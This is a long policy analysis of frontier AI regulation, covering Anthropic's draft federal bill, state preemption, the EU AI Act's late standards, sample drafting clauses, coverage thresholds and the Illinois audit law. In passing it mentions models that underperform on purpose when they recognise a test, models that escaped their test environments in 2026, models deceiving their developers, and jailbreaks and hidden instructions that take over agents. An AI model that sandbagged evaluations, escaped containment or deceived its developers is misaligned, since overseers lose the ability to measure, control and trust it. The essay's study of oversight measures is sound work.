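Anthropic's draft would let the government act against a model only over a near-term risk, from one of the three causes it lists, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

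The figures match those in California's Senate Bill 53, which uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for. That is a modest burden, and the high threshold means companies needn't plan for small harms. Anthropic's draft uses the figures to define when the government may intervene, so a high threshold prevents the government from using this power against smaller harms. A model that helped criminals cheat pensioners out of $5 billion would not qualify either, because that kind of fraud isn't among the listed causes. It is also unclear how likely the harm has to be. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion epidemic is a very serious risk, but a judge might not call it imminent.

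Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second claim is plausible, because the draft would seemingly rule out the export control order that shut down Anthropic's own models in June. But the government issued that order without a published standard, and the draft would give companies both a standard and a decision by a judge. The original FRONTIER Act also tried to limit how the government could act. Its emergency orders would have been the only means by which any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer could get a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary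 would have to justify the order. Under that version, the government could stop the model and then defend its decision, while under Anthropic's draft it would have to persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act's order is better for a model that might already be helping someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's draft is also narrower than the framework the company published in June, and its public position has since changed again. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline that included risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, and independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also proposed safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing further, and a possible 60-to-90-day wait before they could use a powerful new model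 to develop its successor. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied that slowing down is not enough. If Anthropic now supports Amodei's outline, its October draft is a poor guide to what the company would accept.

### A federal floor or a single rulebook

A federal law also has to settle whether states may require more. Earlier proposals mostly would have prevented this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would let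 more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills would now override stronger state laws.

Technology companies would prefer one national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. The cost of complying with three nearly identical state laws on safety frameworks must be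 far smaller.

The case for a floor is strongest while the federal rule is weak or untested, because states can then try stricter versions. If every state requires only a plan, nobody learns whether requiring a measured result would work better. The case for a single rulebook grows as states start to set technical requirements, because a company can write one plan that satisfies three states but can't easily run a different safeguard in each.

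That could happen soon in California. On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations from a review he had ordered in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards, and that developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations would move California from requiring plans to deciding what the plans must achieve.

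Neither Congress nor California is certain to act. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need, and far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto by the president, who prefers voluntary commitments. In California, Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to turn the recommendations into law.

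## Keeping the rule open to better safeguards

A legislature can write a rule around one safeguard and find a year later that a better one exists. Anthropic replaced its first misuse classifier in about a year, and few statutes change that quickly. Leaving the technical details out of the law avoids this problem, but then each developer measures its safeguards in its own way and nobody can compare the results.

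### What it costs to standardise too early

A law or standard that names a method gradually locks it in. Developers buy the method, auditors learn to check it, and testers collect attacks that suit it. A rival method then has to pass tests designed around the old one, and investors have little reason to fund a safeguard that customers can't legally rely on. Password rules show how long this can last. In 2003, NIST guidance recommended complicated passwords and regular changes, and people responded with predictable variations on their old passwords. NIST dropped the advice in 2017, and Bill Burr, who had written it, said he regretted much of it. For years afterward, the payment card industry's security standard still required a change every 90 days.

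A detailed standard also lets a company stop once it has met the listed requirements. Suppose a rule listed the 60 or so published jailbreak techniques that FAR.AI collected. A safety team with a limited budget would defend against those and pass its audit, but no one would be responsible for defending against a technique that appeared the next month until the list changed.

If a rule pushes every developer towards the same safeguard, one attack may defeat them all. As an invented example, suppose five developers each run a classifier, and attackers have a 10% chance of breaking each one in a given year. If the classifiers fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in 100,000, and the chance that at least one fails is about 41%. If all five developers use the same classifier, both chances are 10%. Someone who wants a weapon recipe needs only one weak model,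 so variety may help them. Variety is a better defence against attacks whose damage grows with the number of systems they reach, such as hidden instructions that take over AI agents at thousands of businesses at once. If the shared classifier is free to download, as HaloGuard is, attackers can also practise on their own copy.

Standards favour large companies because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. The best estimates are for the EU AI Act's "high-risk" systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added cost for each of certain high-risk systems. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, estimates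 that a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The setup cost is 10% to 17% of a year's revenue for a company that earns €2 million, and less than 0.02% for one that earns €2 billion. Companies that already have such a system would pay much less.

The EU has since extended simpler documentation and lower fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also stay under a financial limit, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For frontier developers, the largest fixed cost would probably be testing. Very few could match OpenAI's automated searches for jailbreaks if a rule required it.

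### What it costs to have no standard

Without a shared standard, companies repeat work. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one country may class an AI system as low risk and another as high risk, so its developer has to assess it twice. They argue that this burdens small companies most, so a lack of standards can hurt the same companies that early standards do. They propose a label that software can read, with standard measures of bias, energy use and the origins of training data, and a version number so that the measures can change. None of these covers how well a model resists misuse, so the label would need another measure for safeguards.

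Test results also become hard to compare. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of harmful requests would fall just short of FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak, but it would count for a tester whose threshold was 50%. Two companies could truthfully report different numbers of universal jailbreaks for models that are equally easy to jailbreak.

Buyers who can't tell good protection from bad may end up with none. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the second-hand car market in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. As an invented example, suppose a bank would pay $100,000 a year extra for an AI agent that resists hidden instructions, and this protection costs a developer $60,000 to provide. If half of all developers provide it and the bank can't tell which, the bank will pay at most $50,000 extra. The careful developers lose $10,000 on each sale and eventually drop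 the protection, even though the bank would have paid enough to cover its cost. A trusted common test would solve this problem. It would do less for safeguards that stop AI from helping people make weapons, because buyers have little reason to pay for those.

### How regulation has changed innovation

Privacy law provides some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed,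 so fewer attempts probably mean fewer successes. The study compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in the market could explain part of the fall. It also does not estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in young European technology companies with deals in American ones. They found that the number of European deals each week fell by about 18% relative to the American trend. Their study covered the law's first months, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply it.

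The GDPR also seems to have favoured large suppliers for a time. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied their advertising and analytics tools. In the week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to keep the biggest ones. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers had recovered.

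Environmental rules have a better record. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched companies in the EU's carbon market, which makes large plants pay for their emissions and lets them choose how to cut emissions, with similar companies outside it. Patenting of low-carbon technology rose by as much as 10% among the companies in the market, and their other patenting did not fall. The catalytic converter is an older example of a technology prompted by a strict target.

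*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses research on environmental rules to argue that the conflict between safety rules and innovation is overstated. It cites the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt inventions that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. It also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead to cleaner inventions.

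Abiri mainly argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he argues that a country would be giving up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. But a few months might be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Abiri also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the venture capital study found the opposite after the GDPR. His claim that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD is overstated, since subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped both companies.

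The form of the rules may explain much of the difference. The carbon market and the car emissions limits set a result that instruments could measure and rewarded any method that achieved it. The GDPR imposed broad duties on companies of every size and left them to work out the details. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) argues that this lack of clarity, and the resulting costs, disproportionately harmed small and medium-sized companies. With so few cases, this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a rule that rewarded measured resistance to jailbreaks could create demand for better safeguards, while a vague duty on thousands of small companies would mostly create demand for legal advice.

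### Europe's late standards

The EU has tried to combine general legal duties with detailed standards. The AI Act requires, for example, that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to turn such duties into instructions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it fits the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it meets the matching part of the Act.

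In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the revised deadline as August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the drafting committee, gives it as August 2026. The committee missed both dates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act, on quality management, in July 2026. The Official Journal published its reference in October, more than three years after the request. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows that the standards on risk management, cybersecurity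 and human oversight were still drafts in July.

The committee blamed the delay on the technical complexity of the work, the time needed for agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Pouget and Zuhdi had warned in 2024 of a deeper problem. A good product standard leaves little to interpretation. The Commission's specification for HIV tests, for example, sets the number of experiments, who should run them and the scores a test must reach. Engineers can check ordinary software or an engine piece by piece, but they can judge most modern AI only by testing its behaviour, and the results may not hold in a new situation. When the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated all eight middling or poor for maturity and detail.

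The delay then held up the high-risk rules. The European Commission warned in its 2025 amendment proposal that missing standards and slow national authorities could significantly raise the cost of compliance, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the same reasons for postponing the rules. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment came into force six days before the first of the original dates, so careful companies had already spent money preparing for that deadline.

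Postponing the rules may also exempt some systems permanently. Systems released before the high-risk rules apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to public authorities. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, who says a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely. The German Green politician Sergey Lagodinsky calls this an incentive to release the riskiest systems early. It is not yet known whether companies are doing so. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) instead argues that the Act demands too much and that the amendment delayed its rules without fixing them.

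Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when standards are published, and advises companies not to count on another extension. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them. Developers of general-purpose models already have to do so. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models, and the code of practice it offers instead gives no presumption of conformity.

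CEN and CENELEC responded to the pressure by letting some drafts skip the final vote. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can do so if it gets a positive result in public consultation, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The two organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

### Releasing rough practices and revising them

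Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should treat safety practices as they treat their products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment and later joined Anthropic.

Karnofsky argued against waiting for mature risk management, which took decades to develop in other industries. Waiting that long would mean either halting AI development or letting it continue with no restrictions. Nuclear regulators can quantify a reactor's risks because they know which few failures matter. To do the same for AI and biological weapons, a company would need to know which steps AI can help with, for whom and by how much, and there may be no solid answers until a dangerous model exists. He preferred rough commitments that companies openly labelled as preliminary,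 such as Google DeepMind's first safety framework. He advised critics to pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and resolves the open questions. He wrote that policymakers should encourage quick development and constant revision instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting.

The record since then supports him on methods. Anthropic's classifiers improved through repeated release and repair. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives another example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It reported success in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published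 the goal and the test in advance, so outsiders can at least compare the result with the promise.

Companies have a much worse record on promises that restrain them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky advocated the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports the company's own assessment that its earlier policy had produced somewhat stronger safeguards, led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and shaped laws in California and New York, but had not produced agreement about how dangerous any model was. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old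 promises and that breaking them will make future cooperation harder.

The new policy requires risk reports every three to six months and a public list of goals that Anthropic says it will try not to make less ambitious. thezvi objects that Anthropic can change any of the policy at any time, so readers have to trust it. The policy does well on Karnofsky's tests because Anthropic revises it often and in public, but those tests don't measure whether the revisions strengthen or weaken the protection.

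A law can make that distinction by letting developers change their methods freely while requiring a regulator's consent before they lower the level of protection. It would also bind competitors, which would answer the executive's objection.

### Drafting tools

Legislators can write such flexibility into a mandate in several ways, as the sample clauses below illustrate. In each clause, "section 2" is the main duty, such as preventing a model from helping with weapons, and a "listed method" is a safeguard that the regulator has approved for meeting that duty.

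| Tool | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Equivalent methods | A developer may use an unlisted method if an independent evaluator finds that it stops at least as many harmful attempts as a listed method and blocks no more harmless requests. |
| Review and expiry | Each listing expires after 18 months unless the regulator renews it on the basis of new tests. The duty in section 2 does not expire. |
| Standards outside the statute | The regulator shall revise the technical standard at least once a year. A developer that follows the current edition is presumed to meet section 2. The previous edition remains valid for six months. |
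| Trial permission | The regulator may let a developer replace a listed method with a new one for up to six months, if the listed method keeps running in the background and records what it would have blocked. |
| Protection from penalties | The regulator may not fine a developer for harm that a listed method failed to prevent, if the developer used the method correctly and promptly fixed every weakness it knew of. This section does not limit anyone's right to sue. |
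| Shared research | Within a year of first relying on a new safeguard to meet section 2, a developer shall publish how it works and how well it performs. It may withhold details that would help someone defeat it. |

The equivalence clause depends on how the methods are compared. If the evaluator's attacks were all designed for the old method, a new one may pass despite weaknesses that nobody tested. A small company may also keep an inferior listed method because proving that a better one works would cost more than using it. Free government testing would help. If the regulator is slow to answer, the developer can keep using the listed method, so the delay does less harm than delaying the release of a whole model would.

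The EU achieves something similar with the phrase "state of the art". Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably do it because they lack adequate safeguards. The law lists examples such as data cleaning, refusal training and filters, but doesn't require any particular safeguard. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, without an amendment. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly what the law requires on a given day, and a court may decide years later that a company fell short.

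Expiry dates work only if someone does the review. The US law that protects companies when they share information about hacking threats had a ten-year limit. Congress did not renew it in time, so it lapsed on 30 September 2025, and companies went without its protection for about six weeks. Under the sample clause, the approvals expire but the duty remains, which limits the damage from a missed review. A busy regulator might still renew every listing without reviewing it, which would bring back lock-in.

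Updating standards outside the statute avoids the legislature's delays but, as Europe found, can bring new ones. The public may also be unable to see who writes the standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complainant had asked about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the drafting committee. Wasi and colleagues add that large companies can capture a standard and use it to keep others out. Pouget and Zuhdi report that European standard-setters were reluctant to decide how much risk to people's rights was acceptable, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. A legislature should therefore set the level of protection itself and leave only the methods to the standard.

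Trial permissions let a regulator see a new safeguard in use before approving it. The EU requires every member state to have a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing new AI systems. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline to August 2027 and lets the Commission's AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. A safeguard against misuse is hard to test this way because a trial with a few thousand ordinary users may not attract any serious attackers, so the regulator would need to hire some. Running the old safeguard in the background shows which requests the two treat differently, but it can't reveal attacks that both miss.

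Protection from penalties gives companies a reason to adopt an approved method early. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, they have a year to catch up. But a company may stay with the approved method after learning of a better one, because the better one carries no protection. The sample clause therefore covers only companies that fix known weaknesses. It shields them from fines but not from lawsuits, in line with Shavell's argument that liability pushes riskier companies beyond the minimum.

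Sharing research is the most direct way to reduce duplicated work, and it would let a regulator list a method that several companies can supply. It also needs a patent rule, because otherwise a company could publish its method and still sue anyone who used it, as the table-saw case suggests. Attackers may also learn from published research, and developers have less reason to pay for inventing their best safeguards if they must give them to competitors. The one-year delay in the sample clause gives the inventor a head start. Publication doesn't guarantee adoption, as the gaps FAR.AI found between developers show.

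## Deciding who is covered and checking compliance

Even an up-to-date rule won't work if it misses the companies whose models could do serious harm, or if officials can't tell whether those companies obey it. Lawmakers can decide which companies to cover based on the computing power used in training, revenue, what the models can do, or place in the supply chain.

### Four tests for coverage

California, New York and Illinois start with the computing power used to train a model. Their laws apply to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions) to train. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety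 Measures Act* also counts any later training, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages.

But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls such thresholds arbitrary for this reason. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations by outside estimates, about a thirtieth of the threshold. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴. Lowering the threshold would not bring ESM3 under the Illinois law, which covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. The law therefore does not cover specialised biology models, although some could help create a pathogen.

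Two trends will also change which companies the computing test covers. As National Law Review points out, more companies will cross the line as chips get cheaper. Better training methods let developers of dangerous models stay below the line, because a dangerous ability then takes less computing. If methods improved enough to halve the requirement every year (an invented rate), an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and its developer would be outside the law.

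Revenue tests spare small companies. The three states reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding these duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. The test misses companies funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If such a lab trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. The Illinois fines for failing to report an incident also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking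 those fines. Anthropic's draft bill would cover more investor-funded labs by counting research budgets as well as revenue. A fixed dollar threshold also covers more companies each year as prices rise.

A test of measured ability comes closest to measuring the danger directly. Executive Order 14409 uses one, a secret benchmark of hacking skill. The European Union combines a computing threshold with an assessment of ability. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities. An ability test would catch a small, efficient model that a computing test misses, but it would miss dangers that the benchmark doesn't cover and models that do worse on purpose when they recognise a test. Cheaper chips don't weaken an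 ability test, but it goes out of date when the questions leak into training data or when every new model passes. A developer may also not know its duties until training is over, because the model has to be tested to find out whether the law applies.

When several companies handle a model, their roles in the supply chain determine who is responsible for it. According to CSIS, the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers, while an earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power. A law that covers only developers misses a company that takes an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Beier and MacCarthy would drop the distinction between developers and sellers and cover whoever provides a model to the public, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both develop and sell their models. This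 rule would be simpler, but it would miss models that companies use only internally. Several of the models that got out of their test environments in 2026 had not yet been released to the public.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use computing power as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what their developers must do. This is probably the best use of computing power as a measure. A legislature could set the threshold low, require only cheap tests for models above it, and base any expensive duties on the results. It would also need a way to change the threshold. From 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend changes in a yearly report, but only the legislature can make them.

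### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulating the wrong part of the supply chain can reduce safety, not just leave someone out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak rule makes products less safe than no rule at all.

In the model, a base developer makes a general AI model, and an adapter turns it into a product for one purpose, such as medical advice. A regulator first announces a safety floor, the minimum level of safety that the base developer, the adapter or both must reach. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The base developer chooses how safe to make its AI model, and the adapter decides how much safety to add before selling the product. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

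In the paper's smallest case, safety is a single number and the product earns revenue equal to its final safety, *s*. The base developer pays *b*² to bring the model to safety *b*, and the adapter pays (*s* − *b*)² to raise it from *b* to *s*. If the base developer's share of revenue is δ, the profits are

base developer: δ × *s* − *b*²

adapter: (1 − δ) × *s* − (*s* − *b*)²

Without a rule, the base developer supplies δ/2 of safety and the adapter adds (1 − δ)/2, so final safety is 0.50 however they split the revenue. The adapter adds the same amount whatever it receives, so any extra safety from the base developer makes the final product safer and increases revenue.

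A floor on the adapter breaks that connection. If the adapter has to reach 0.49 anyway, the base developer can do less and leave the adapter to make up the difference.

| Rule | Safety of the base model | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the adapter only | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the base developer and 1.00 on the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

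When the floor applies only to the adapter, the companies agree to give the base developer about 88% of the revenue, and the base developer does just enough safety work for the adapter to break even. Final safety falls only slightly here because the floor is just below the level the companies would have reached anyway. A lower floor can reduce safety more. If the revenue split stayed equal, the paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 would reduce safety, by up to a quarter. The base developer would ignore a floor below 0.375 because it would lose more revenue by cutting its own safety work than it would save.

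Floors on both companies double final safety and raise both profits. Their combined profit would be highest at a safety level of 1.00, with each company doing half the work, but they can't get there by agreement because the adapter moves last. Once the base developer has done its half, the adapter earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it promised. The floors make that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

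They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In these versions too, weak safety floors that fell mostly on the adapter backfired. Floors on both companies could raise performance along with safety when work on either performance or safety made the other cheaper. When safety work made performance more expensive, the companies invested less in performance.

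Several of the model's assumptions fit AI safeguards badly. One is that an adapter can only add safety, whereas a person who downloads an open-weight model can remove it. Another is that revenue rises with safety, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives legal advice, but a classifier that blocks biology questions may drive customers away. The model also assumes that every company obeys the floor and that the regulator can measure safety as one number. The effect depends on market structure too, and disappears in Tsoy's model, where several downstream firms compete.

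The paper is still a good reason not to set weak safety rules for hospitals or banks that use AI while setting none for model makers. The state frontier laws avoid this mistake because they place duties on model makers.

### What companies and their staff report

Self-reporting is the cheapest way to check compliance. Besides publishing their frameworks, large developers in Illinois and California must send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. A materially false statement is illegal in Illinois, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A regulator who has only the company's account will rarely discover that it is false. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends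 on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on putting the Californian law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They treat it partly as a way to collect evidence, since the companies have most of the expertise and the state needs to learn from them. They identify three early decisions that will shape the system for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. Detail matters because a vague framework gives a regulator nothing to check. They conclude that California needs more organisations able to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

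The definitions support their concern about incidents. Under the Illinois law, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company might therefore have no duty to report it until somebody was hurt. California's definition is similar, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Many of the test escapes of 2026 would probably fall outside these definitions unless the model had deceived its developer.

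The deadlines have received more attention than the definitions. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours to report an incident and California allows 15 days, but all three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In November, a panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended cutting California's deadline to 48 hours and widening the range of reportable incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting". The wider range would probably do more good than the shorter deadline, because a deadline has no effect on incidents that companies don't have to report.

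Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out, but the laws protect few of them. In Illinois and California, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a classifier has been off for a week has no protection under these sections, although general whistleblower laws may help. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. Newsom's panel would add contractors and former employees, who often risk the least by speaking. Covered employees in California can sue if a company retaliates. In Illinois, large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and report complaints every quarter to directors and officers, except any who are accused.

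### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers' compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, in July 2026. Large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027 and share the cost of administering the law. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

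Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies.

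The auditor's signed report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods they used and the information they reviewed. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years. Regulators can ask for access, but they also get a redacted version. The company may make redactions to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

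The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. Nobody else can sue under the law. A company can instead follow a federal standard that the state recognises as equivalent, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

### Whether audit laws work

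No frontier developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, so the evidence comes from other audit laws. The closest is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the duty applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges that for itself. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while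 state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Illinois should have less trouble identifying who must comply. A company knows its own revenue and computing power, and the state will publish a list of registered large developers, so outsiders can notice if one is missing. Still, New York's experience shows that hardly anyone may obey an audit law for years if officials don't check compliance.

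An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether audits are honest. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with 473 industrial plants that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate results.

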